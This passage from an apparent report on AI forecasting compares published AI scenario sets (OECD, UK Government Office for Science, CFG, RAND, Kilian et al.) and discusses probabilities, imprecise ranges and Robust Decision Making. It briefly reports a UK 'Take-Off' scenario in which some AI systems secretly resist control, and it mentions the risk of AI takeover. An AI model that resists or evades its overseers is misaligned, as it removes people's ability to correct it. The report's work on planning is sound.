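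The predictions of nine people who have little confidence in them are weak evidence for a ranking. An expected level of ability also doesn't show which scenario is most likely. For example, someone who gives the four scenarios chances of 35, 10, 15 and 40 percent has a median in "progress continues" but thinks both extremes are much more likely.

The stall scenario is already out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of METR's interval for its time horizon, 5 hours, is above the 4 hours that the scenario gives for 2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

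### Overlapping stories from the UK government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published in 2025. The first set started from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate. The team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It then compared every pair of outcomes and dropped the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts chose five of these by voting on which were most diverse and informative, not on which were most likely.

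The 2026 update separates the effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which brings the uncertainties to six. Each now has a five-point scale, so there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sets of scores. The office again chose five scenarios:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows, and AI disrupts less than people expected.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse spreads.
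- **Augmented Growth:** progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** progress continues, and AI displaces large numbers of office workers.
- **Take-Off:** from 2029, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems secretly resist control.

Two of these scenarios involve slower progress, two involve continued progress and one involves a takeoff, but these counts don't indicate how likely each outcome is. The office added Augmented Growth partly to balance the risks in the set with opportunities. It also assumed in every scenario that the UK government does not intervene, so any probability assigned to a scenario would be conditional on that assumption.

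The office states that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The real future will contain elements of each and may move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 100 percent, as they would if exactly one scenario had to happen. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that progress slows, a 50 percent chance that open models nearly match private ones, and a 30 percent chance of both. The first two figures add up to 110 percent because both include the 30 percent overlap. The chance that at least one of the two happens is 60 + 50 − 30, or 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for neither.

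Taking each story literally removes the overlap but leaves many possible outcomes uncovered. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, considerable public opposition to AI and a narrower gap between the US and China, among many other details. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is only 11 percent. Five such stories would cover little more than half of the total probability, even if no two could happen together.

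A planner who wants probabilities could assign them to the three speeds of progress instead. By 2030, progress will have slowed, continued or taken off, and only one of these can be true once someone defines the boundaries between them. The same approach would work for the four OECD scenarios, but the planner would need a rule for classifying mixed cases. For example, the OECD variation "Forgetful AI" matches the "continues" scenario on six of the nine scales and the "slows" scenario on two, and falls below both on social interaction.

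The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its work, but some of its main findings are about likelihood. It expects AI capabilities to keep increasing, and even the lowest score on its capability scale represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. Its scenarios therefore don't include a stall, which the OECD paper describes as plausible. The office also expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete at that level, is less likely.

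### Fifteen million combinations

The UK team's step of removing incoherent combinations comes from general morphological analysis, a method for problems with many hard-to-measure variables. The analyst lists the problem's dimensions and the possible conditions of each, forms configurations by taking one condition from every dimension, and removes those with contradictory conditions.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used the method on a much larger scale. Their 14 dimensions include the speed of takeoff, the date of advanced AI, the kind of competition between developers and the strength of international governance. They report 47 conditions, but their calculation uses 46, because four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three. The number of configurations is

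4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544.

Nobody can read 15 million configurations, so analysts check conditions in pairs. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs across different dimensions, and ruling out one pair removes every configuration that contains it. For example, takeoff speed has four conditions and the date has three, so ruling out one combination of speed and date removes a twelfth of all configurations, about 1.26 million. A configuration that passes every check is coherent but not necessarily likely, so the method on its own produces plausible alternatives without ranking them.

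To add likelihoods, Kilian and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from forums and conferences on AI risk. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many participants found harder to judge. These are the average ratings for takeoff and for the arrival of AI that can do most human cognitive tasks.

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate takeoff that surprises society (months to under ten years) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
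| Moderate takeoff that rivals pursue on purpose (months to under ten years) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast takeoff (minutes to days) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Slow takeoff (decades or longer) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Arrival in 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arrival in over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Arrival in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.88 for takeoff and 1.51 for arrival, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. The team told participants to rate each condition independently. The periods also overlap from 2035 to 2039, because in the survey "under 20 years" meant before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" meant 2035 to 2070.

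The ratings make more sense as a ranking, with a moderate takeoff first, a fast one second and a slow one third. Arrival in 20 to 40 years ranks above the other two periods, which are nearly tied. But the ranking of arrival periods is outdated. AI Impacts' latest survey gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, under a stricter definition, so half the probability now falls in the period that Kilian's participants rated lowest in 2022.

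### Why averaged pairs mislead

Kilian and colleagues then rated combinations by averaging the ratings of their conditions. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair could have at most 0.51, because two conditions cannot occur together more often than the less likely one occurs. If the two conditions were also independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.51 × 0.55, or 0.28.

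Averaging also does not account for whether two conditions are compatible. Survey participants gave 0.27 to a low-capability future, in which AI improves only marginally. Its average with a slow takeoff is 0.30, and its average with a fast takeoff is 0.36. The nearly contradictory pairing with a fast takeoff therefore ranks above the natural pairing with a slow one, unless the consistency check removes the contradictory pair first.

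The problem gets worse as scenarios include more conditions. If fourteen independent conditions each have a probability of 0.6, the average probability is 0.6, but the chance that all of them occur is less than one in a thousand. An average is less misleading if it is read as a rough score for how familiar or expected the parts of a scenario seem.

A clustering program then sorted pairs with similar scores into four groups, and the team developed one scenario from each. The user chooses the number of groups in this kind of analysis, so the data did not determine the number of scenarios. Two pairs can also have similar scores without belonging in the same future. The team reports 1,120 pairs after removing redundant ones, but even 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs, so the list seems to contain some repeats.

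In one of the resulting scenarios, Emergence, a fast takeoff happens before 2042, during an arms race, under the control of a single company or government programme outside the West. The team describes it as less likely than the other three but more consequential. This ranking in words is a Level 3 result in form. Because of the averaging, though, the ratings of single conditions are better evidence than the ranking of whole scenarios.

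The survey also shows which conditions go together. The ratings for a fast takeoff are strongly negatively correlated with those for arrival in over 40 years. More generally, the conditions fall into two clusters, one with slower takeoffs and widely distributed AI, the other with fast takeoffs and centralised control. The survey could have obtained usable conditional probabilities by asking participants directly how likely a fast takeoff would be if AI arrived early.

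### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in 2025. Its team started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One asks whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another asks whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

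Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for contradictions in groups of three answers as well as in pairs. For example, it ruled out a future in which one developer is a year ahead of all its competitors, the US is less than a year ahead of China, and no international agreement exists. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, at least if the leading developer is American.

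The team also removed combinations that it considered implausible or irrelevant, and these cuts are easier to dispute. It left out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as such a high priority. But governments might start a race because they expect automation. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers. It notes that such futures are not unlikely.

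After comments from 20 outside experts, the remaining combinations became five families of scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Some have alternative endings. Diplomacy, for example, can lead to carefully licensed progress or to a pause that breaks down. Takeoff speed does not vary separately. The original 25 factors included a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, but the team dropped it because they thought it would matter mainly by making AI harder to align with human goals.

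CFG gives numbers for each scenario family but not its likelihood. The compute for the largest training run starts by growing 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows over time in both. Even the higher figure is below the historical rate, which the OECD paper puts at more than fourfold a year. So none of the five families covers a future in which compute keeps growing at its historical rate.

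### Positions instead of stories

In RAND's review of forecasts, Sarma and colleagues identify three archetypes among forecasters, each based on answers to three disputed questions: how far current methods can take AI, how fast AI will transform the economy, and how fast capabilities will grow during takeoff. Separating these questions makes it easier to see why two forecasters disagree, because they may share an answer to one and differ on another. Even two possible answers to each question would make eight combinations, so three archetypes cannot represent every position.

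The review largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, perhaps at a different pace. Sarma and colleagues accept that another long slump in AI research is plausible and list possible causes, including tighter credit, a public backlash and a lack of chips, but they do not develop such a future in detail. A planner using the RAND review would therefore need to add a stall scenario from the OECD paper or a plateau scenario from the CFG set.

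Several of these groups draw on the same people. Hobbs and Docherty of the OECD team contributed to the CFG scenarios, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and Kilian both gave feedback on the RAND review. All five sets include a takeoff, but because of this overlap they are not five independent judgements that a takeoff is plausible.

### Unable to rank, or unwilling

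The four sets that leave their futures unranked do so for different reasons. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Sarma and colleagues also chose not to rank their futures, and add that a definitive date for AGI would be misleadingly precise.

The Government Office for Science gives two reasons for not assigning likelihoods to its scenarios. It chose to put likelihood outside the project's scope, and it argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. If the second reason holds for AI, nobody could give these futures sound probabilities, whatever the project's scope. Hobbs and colleagues come closest to saying that they tried to assign probabilities and could not, though they describe the task as difficult rather than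 impossible.

These objections apply mostly to numerical probabilities, and scenarios can be ranked by likelihood without them. The OECD interviews and the UK findings both suggest that slower progress is more likely than a complete stall, though neither team ranks its scenarios.

| Set | Horizon | Method | Takeoff included? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | Under 20 to over 40 years | Morphological analysis, survey ratings, clustering | Yes, at several speeds | Ranked in words, from averaged ratings |
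| CFG, 2025 | Early 2030s | Nine yes-or-no questions, cut for coherence, plausibility and relevance | Yes, one family of five | Unranked by choice |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 | Research review, nine interviews, trend extrapolation | Yes, within "progress accelerates" | Unranked because likelihoods are difficult to assign; interviews suggest a partial ranking |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | No fixed date | Review of forecasts, sorted by three disputed questions | Yes, as one of the three questions | Unranked by choice |
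| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Six uncertainties, research and expert workshops | Yes, one scenario of five | Unranked and overlapping; likelihood out of scope |

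## Whether scenarios should carry likelihoods

A planner who receives AI scenarios without likelihoods, such as the UK government's five, still has to decide how much money and attention to give each one. Some philosophers and forecasters think people should always put probabilities on the future, even rough ones. Many specialists in deep uncertainty think inventing probabilities does more harm than omitting them. Two compromises are to state only which futures are possible or to give each future a range of probabilities.

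### A wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues for using probabilities. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify either a short timeline or a long one, so everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Well-informed people still disagree about AI, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the others' judgment is almost never better than their own.

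Forecasters with a reputation for bold dates often give wide probability distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he kept that median but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

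A single date hides this spread. Kokotajlo's distribution gives AI at that level a 28 percent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after and 24 percent later still. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one. Forecasters who name a year can also lose credibility if it passes without the predicted event. Ord expects some loss of credibility over *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues intended as an illustration but many news outlets reported as a firm prediction.

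Ord warns that wide uncertainty doesn't allow planners to pick whichever plausible timeline suits them. He compares planners who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the events have begun.

Ord recommends a portfolio of work. He argues that governments should put more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. But he would also include projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a 20 percent chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise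 have. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk do too few long-term projects.

The weak point of this approach is the basis for its numbers. Ord calls the uncertainty deep, but a full distribution is a Level 2 statement, and no stable trend shows whether the chance of waiting more than a century is 10 percent or 2 percent. A defender can answer that planners cannot avoid weighting scenarios, and that publishing the weights at least lets critics dispute them. A ministry that spends nine tenths of its AI budget on dangers expected before 2030, for example, is treating early arrival as likely or unusually important, even if it publishes no probability.

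### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

Some people accept a wide distribution of arrival dates but still think most people working on AI risk should focus on the early part. Few people work on the problem now, so each extra person makes more difference. Plans for the next few years can also rely on companies and technologies that already exist. Early arrival is probably more dangerous, and work aimed at it often remains useful if AI comes later.

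Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a piece of work if a given timeline turns out to be true. The value of planning for a timeline is then its probability times its leverage. For example, if early arrival has a 20 percent probability and later arrival has a 50 percent probability, work on early arrival is the better choice only if its leverage is more than 2.5 times as high.

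The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time would let people working on the problem gather money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. A later takeoff would probably also be slower, giving institutions longer to respond.

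Forethought estimates that, if AI systems don't seize control, the future would be worth 30 to 50 percent more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. Researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut. Funders probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. For work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years.

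The note describes itself as rough, and its estimates rest on contestable judgements, including that greater Chinese influence would make the future worse. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that most people should focus on one timeline. The argument also requires probabilities for the competing timelines, since nobody can weigh a timeline's leverage against its likelihood without some idea of how likely it is.

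### Whether probabilities have to be exact

Ord's distribution implies one exact probability for any period. The philosopher James Joyce and others hold that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, a rational person should not have exact probabilities. Elga (2010) argues against this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

His example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent looks more honest. But Elga thinks a range gives bad guidance about what to do. Suppose someone has that range for a claim *H* and hears that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

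| | If *H* is true | If *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of *H* is below 60 percent, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 percent, so anyone with an exact probability will accept at least one. Someone whose range runs from 10 to 80 percent can see each bet as optional, turn both down and miss a guaranteed $5. A funder could make the same mistake with two projects, one that succeeds if AI arrives early and one that succeeds if it arrives late. With no firm view on the date, the funder might reject each project, even though funding both was certain to succeed overall.

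Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. One is to judge each bet by the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. But if the evidence cannot justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it can hardly justify betting as if that were the probability. Another rule requires anyone who refuses Bet A to plan to accept Bet B. Elga objects that for someone who cares only about money, Bet B has the same consequences whether or not Bet A came first, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

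The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that a rational person may turn down both bets, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against this view. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A funder can avoid the loss by judging the two projects together, since the pair produces a gain whatever the probability of *H*.

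Even if Elga is right that rational people should have exact probabilities, this doesn't give a government one number to use, because he allows that two rational people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities. A ministry with two such advisers still faces conflicting rankings.

### The case against numbers

Walker and colleagues warn that a policy designed for the most likely future may fail when something else happens. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes how probabilities encourage such policies. Planners treat the most likely scenario as certain and ignore the rest of the forecast, even when the probabilities are sound.

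Betz also doubts that the probabilities are often sound. One mistake is to derive them by counting models. If six out of ten published models of AI produced a fast takeoff, the chance of a fast takeoff would not necessarily be 60 percent. That inference assumes that each model is equally likely to be right and that the ten either cover every possibility or are a random sample of possible models. But modellers do not choose their equations at random, and several models of AI have contributors and ideas in common.

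Another mistake is to rely on experts' probabilities without evidence that they can judge the particular question. In one study that Betz cites, the probabilities that climate scientists gave for changes in Atlantic Ocean currents were inconsistent with one another. AI researchers' forecast dates change with the wording of the question, which raises the same doubt. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Wright and a colleague reviewed expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and other methods, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them for rare, high-impact events.

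Companies that plan with scenarios have practical reasons for leaving out likelihoods. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) quotes Adam Kahane of the oil company Shell, which wrote several about equally plausible scenarios so that managers would not dismiss any of them. Kahane added that people seize on numbers and ignore the more important ideas behind them.

Leaving out likelihoods doesn't stop people from choosing a favourite scenario. In 2015, an auditor reported to the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion. The economy minister said this was enough, although that held for less than a fifth of the estimated range. Betz uses the case to show that anyone can justify almost any policy by picking a suitable scenario from a wide enough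 set.

The deep-uncertainty school answers that planners should test a policy against the whole set of scenarios. That is sound advice, but a minister who wants a particular answer can ignore it as easily as a probability. Ord also disagrees with one popular way of following it, which is to choose the plan with the least regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from the best plan for each future. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his July interview, calls it a mistake to choose that plan over the one with the most impact.

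### What happened to the climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emissions scenarios without likelihoods and treated them all as equally sound. They led to a projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the following century, up from a previous maximum of 3.5 °C. Ha-Duong explains that little of the increase came from new science. The 5.8 °C figure seems to combine a new high-emission scenario with an unchanged high estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

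The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that without probabilities, people would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović defended leaving probabilities out, arguing that nobody could reliably assign them to social and economic trends in the late 21st century. The scientists who led the writing of the IPCC report added that no method for assigning probabilities over a hundred years had enough support to pass the panel's review.

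Other researchers soon supplied the missing numbers. One team put the 90 percent interval for warming between 1990 and 2100 at 1.1 to 4.5 °C, and another put it at 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The two teams disagreed about the distribution, but both intervals imply at most a 10 percent chance of warming of 5.8 °C or more. The IPCC could have reported such an upper bound without choosing between the teams, although two estimates is a small number and both could share an error. Ha-Duong notes that the panel's guidelines on uncertainty later included bounds on probabilities.

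People were still misinterpreting scenarios in 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised treating a high-emission scenario as the default future. Betz describes a related mistake, in which analysts compare every policy with a single "business as usual" scenario, as if they knew what would happen without the policy.

The climate precedent supports Schneider on how people use scenarios, but it doesn't refute Grübler and Nakićenović on whether sound probabilities exist. The comparison also makes AI forecasting look somewhat better grounded than it is. Physics links emissions to warming, so much of the climate dispute was about the inputs, whereas researchers on AI takeoff also disagree about the equations.

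### Detailed stories and equal shares

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. One forecast might claim that AI will fully automate AI research by 2032. Another might make the same claim but add that a cyberattack on a US laboratory will set off a race with China. The second can't be more probable, because the first is true whenever the second is. Many people nevertheless find the second more convincing because it supplies a cause, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

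Scenario writers add details on purpose. Ha-Duong explains that one of their main aims is to help decision-makers recognise unfamiliar events early, and people remember concrete, emotional stories best. The details that prepare a minister for a takeoff may therefore also persuade the minister that one is coming. Writers can reduce this risk by attaching any likelihood to the broad outcome, such as automation by 2032, and saying that the details only illustrate it.

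Leaving scenarios unranked creates a different error, because a reader given three may assign each a probability of one third. Ha-Duong suggests choosing scenarios for which this would do little harm. In a set of three, he would pick extreme futures whose probability could be as high as about a third, so that equal probabilities are consistent with the evidence. This might work for a new set, but it excludes a catastrophic scenario with a 5 percent chance, which may be the one a planner most needs.

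### Listing what is possible

If probabilities claim too much, forecasters can limit themselves to saying which futures are possible. Betz calls this possibilistic prediction in *What's the worst case?* (2010). He counts a future as possible if it is consistent with current scientific knowledge. Scientists can show that some futures meet this test and that others fail it, but nobody has confirmed as possible or ruled out many of the other futures that people have described.

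Leaving out these unresolved futures can be dangerous. In 2001 the IPCC based its range for sea-level rise entirely on climate models that left out a key cause, the melting of polar ice sheets. Scientists knew about the omission, and the range was too narrow. Betz says the panel mistook a lack of evidence that higher seas were possible for evidence that they were impossible.

Betz does not write about AI, but his categories fit it well. The OECD's stall scenario is no longer possible, because AI has already advanced beyond it. Slower progress is possible, since nothing scientists know rules it out. Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible remains unresolved.

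Models are of limited help with this sorting. Betz argues that a simulation can show a future to be possible only if all of its assumptions are consistent with current knowledge, and most models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false. So a run of the AI Futures Model that ends in superintelligence within months does not prove that this can happen. Betz acknowledges that this standard looks devastating for most model-based scenario work.

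One objection to scenarios without likelihoods is that they give planners too little to go on. A list can include both a takeoff within months and a plateau lasting until 2100 without indicating which deserves more money. Ha-Duong adds that leaving scenarios unquantified can lead people to pay unjustified attention to the extremes.

His remedy is to give each future a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, which is an upper limit on its probability. If a horse has a 0.3 possibility of winning a race, its chance of winning is between 0 and 30 percent. A cautious gambler would never bet on this horse, and would bet against it only if the profit were more than 43 cents for every dollar staked. A lower limit of zero suits a detailed scenario, which is almost certain to be wrong in some respect. But broad outcomes, such as arrival before or after a certain date, need a lower limit above zero if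 the evidence gives them some minimum chance.

### A partial ranking

A range with both limits is the usual form of imprecise probability. Suppose that a group of forecasters agrees on these invented ranges for the arrival of some stated level of AI:

| Arrival | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 60% |
| 2030–2044 | 30% | 60% |
| 2045 or later, or never | 5% | 20% |

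Any three probabilities within these ranges that add up to 100 percent are admissible. By a rule Ha-Duong takes from the statistician Peter Walley, one future ranks above another only if it is more probable under every admissible set of numbers. The last period can have at most 20 percent, and the other two have at least 25 and 30 percent, so it always ranks lowest.

The first two periods have no fixed order. The admissible probabilities include 60, 30 and 10 percent, which make arrival before 2030 most likely, and 25, 60 and 15 percent, which make 2030–2044 most likely. Both periods rank above the third, so the ranking is only partial. A single set of futures can therefore be at Level 3 for some comparisons and at Level 4 for others.

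Publishing the periods without a ranking would mislead readers who assume equal shares, because they would give the last period 33 percent when its limit is 20. Publishing the midpoints would make 2030–2044 look more likely than arrival before 2030, at 45 percent versus 42.5, although the forecasters don't agree that it is.

A planner who keeps each person's full forecast can still rank some periods whose ranges overlap. Suppose one forecaster gives the three periods 35, 35 and 30 percent, and another gives them 5, 50 and 45. The range for the second period, 2030–2044, is 35 to 50 percent and the range for the last is 30 to 45, so the ranges alone don't show which is more likely. But both forecasters think 2030–2044 is more likely than the last period, so it is also more likely under any weighted average of their forecasts.

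### Where the limits come from

A forecaster can state a range of probabilities directly by giving a low and a high value. A planner can also collect several people's forecasts and allow every weighted average of them, so they don't have to choose weights as they would in opinion pooling. In a betting market, the gap between what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept gives a range too.

In each case, the outcome depends on who takes part. The invented ranges are close to Kokotajlo's real forecast but far from some others. Published figures imply rough limits for him, for Ord and for the median expert on the LEAP panel:

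| Forecaster | Target | Before 2030 | 2030–2044 | 2045 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28–50% | 26–62% | 10–24% |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10–20% | 30–80% | 10–50% |
| LEAP's median expert | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | at most 40% | at most 40% | at least 60% |

Kokotajlo considers the last of the three periods the least likely, as in the invented example, while LEAP's median expert considers it the most likely. The two forecasts have different targets, so part of this conflict may come from definitions, but a planner who takes both into account can no longer rank the last period as the least likely.

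Leaving out the LEAP experts would restore the ranking. A planner might defend excluding them because they have underestimated progress on benchmarks, while a critic could reply that benchmark scores are weak evidence about the 2040s. A small change in a limit can also affect the ranking. In the invented example, if the upper limit for the last period rose from 20 to 26 percent, that period would still rank below 2030–2044 but would no longer definitely rank below arrival before 2030.

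The range for takeoff is even wider, because some models allow a software explosion and others rule it out. Anyone who publishes such a range should say whose forecast or model sets each end, so that readers can see which ones would change the ranking if excluded.

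## Sorting futures by the decisions they change

A planner can choose a policy without knowing whether a fast or a gradual takeoff is more likely if the same policy is best in both futures. Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that researchers at RAND developed, therefore starts with the policies, looks for the futures in which each one fails, and considers how likely those futures are only at the end. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the purpose of RDM is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

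### Running the analysis backwards

In most policy analysis, analysts agree on the best forecast they can get and then recommend the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act" and do not object to it where predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Where predictions are inaccurate or disputed, people tend either to argue about the forecast and never get to the policy, or to adopt a policy that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

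An RDM study begins with four lists: the policies under consideration, the uncertainties the planner cannot control, the relationships that link policies and conditions to outcomes, and the measures of success. Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a licensing system for the most powerful AI models now, later, or in stages. The uncertainties would include *r* (the ratio that determines whether automated research speeds up), how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and how long a new law takes to pass. A takeoff model would supply many of the relationships. Success might mean that the licensing system is working at least a year before AI can fully automate AI research.

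The analysts then run every policy through many futures, each of which is one set of values for the uncertainties. The range for each uncertainty should include any value that a party to the dispute considers plausible, so the work can start before the parties agree on *r*. Three policies and 1,000 futures make 3,000 runs. Analysts can rarely try every combination of values, so they run a sample that covers the ranges. Even with only two values for each, 17 uncertainties would produce 2¹⁷, or 131,072, futures.

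The share of runs in which a policy fails depends partly on the ranges the analysts choose, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail. Suppose they spread *r* evenly between 0.4 and 2.1, the range that Cunningham and colleagues' list of estimates implies. Then 65 percent of the futures have an *r* above 1. If they stop at 1.2 instead, only 25 percent do, although the analysts have learned nothing more about AI.

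Next they look for conditions that the failures share and try to repair the policy. If the staged plan fails mainly when the law takes more than two years to pass, the government could pass the law early and leave it dormant. They test the revised plan against the same futures and repeat the process until the parties can accept the remaining failures or decide that removing them would cost too much.

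Analysts consider likelihood only at this point, when the question is narrow. Lempert and colleagues ask what one would have to believe to reject option A and choose option B. A government that cannot rank a dozen AI scenarios may still be able to judge whether one combination of conditions is likely enough to justify a more expensive policy.

RDM can also work with less accurate models than predict-then-act, which needs a model accurate enough to recommend the best response. In an RDM study, the model only has to show which assumptions lead to which consequences. An analyst could run a licensing policy through both GATE and the AI Futures Model and keep the results separate, without deciding how much weight each model deserves. If the policy fails in both under similar conditions, the dispute over their equations matters less.

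### Finding what the failures have in common

Nobody can spot the pattern in thousands of runs by reading them. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009) describes scenario discovery, which uses algorithms to find the main sets of future conditions that could lead to unacceptable results. Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method more fully in a 2010 paper. The method usually produces a "box", a range of values for each of a few uncertainties, such as an *r* above 1.1 and a law that takes more than 18 months.

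Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 150 runs contains 120 of those failures. Coverage is 120/200, or 60 percent, and density is 120/150, or 80 percent.

Neither measure is much use alone. A box around all 1,000 runs has a coverage of 100 percent but a density of only 20 percent, and it doesn't show what causes failure. A tiny box with 48 failures in 50 runs has a density of 96 percent but misses more than three quarters of the failures. In the first example, the policy fails in 80 of the 850 runs outside the box, or about 9 percent of the runs a reader would assume are safe, so the analysts may need a second box. They also want few conditions, because a box with nine is hard to explain to a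 minister.

The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box around all the runs and tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each uncertain input's range. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software package for this kind of modelling, PRIM then keeps the smaller box with the greatest improvement and repeats until it meets a stopping rule.

For example, a 5 percent slice contains 50 runs. If the slice with the lowest values of *r* contains only two failures, removing it leaves 198 failures in 950 runs, and density rises from 20 to 20.8 percent. Removing a slice with the average ten failures would leave density unchanged, so PRIM cuts the low values of *r*. It would need about 37 successive 5 percent cuts to reach 150 runs, which is why the method is called patient.

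*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists three faults in PRIM: it tends to overfit, it can return a box that is better than similar boxes but not the best overall, and it does not fully explore the trade-off between coverage and density. An overfitted box includes conditions that happen to match this sample of runs but are unrelated to the failures.

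Bryant and Lempert guard against overfitting by testing each condition for statistical significance. Suppose that dropping a condition on the price of chips enlarges the box from 150 runs to 160 and raises the number of failures in it from 120 to 126. Density without the condition is 78.75 percent. At that rate, 150 runs would contain 120 or more failures about 40 percent of the time by chance, so the condition probably doesn't belong in the box. The 2018 work discards any box with a condition that fails this test. It also runs PRIM on different subsets of the uncertainties to find good boxes that a single search would miss.

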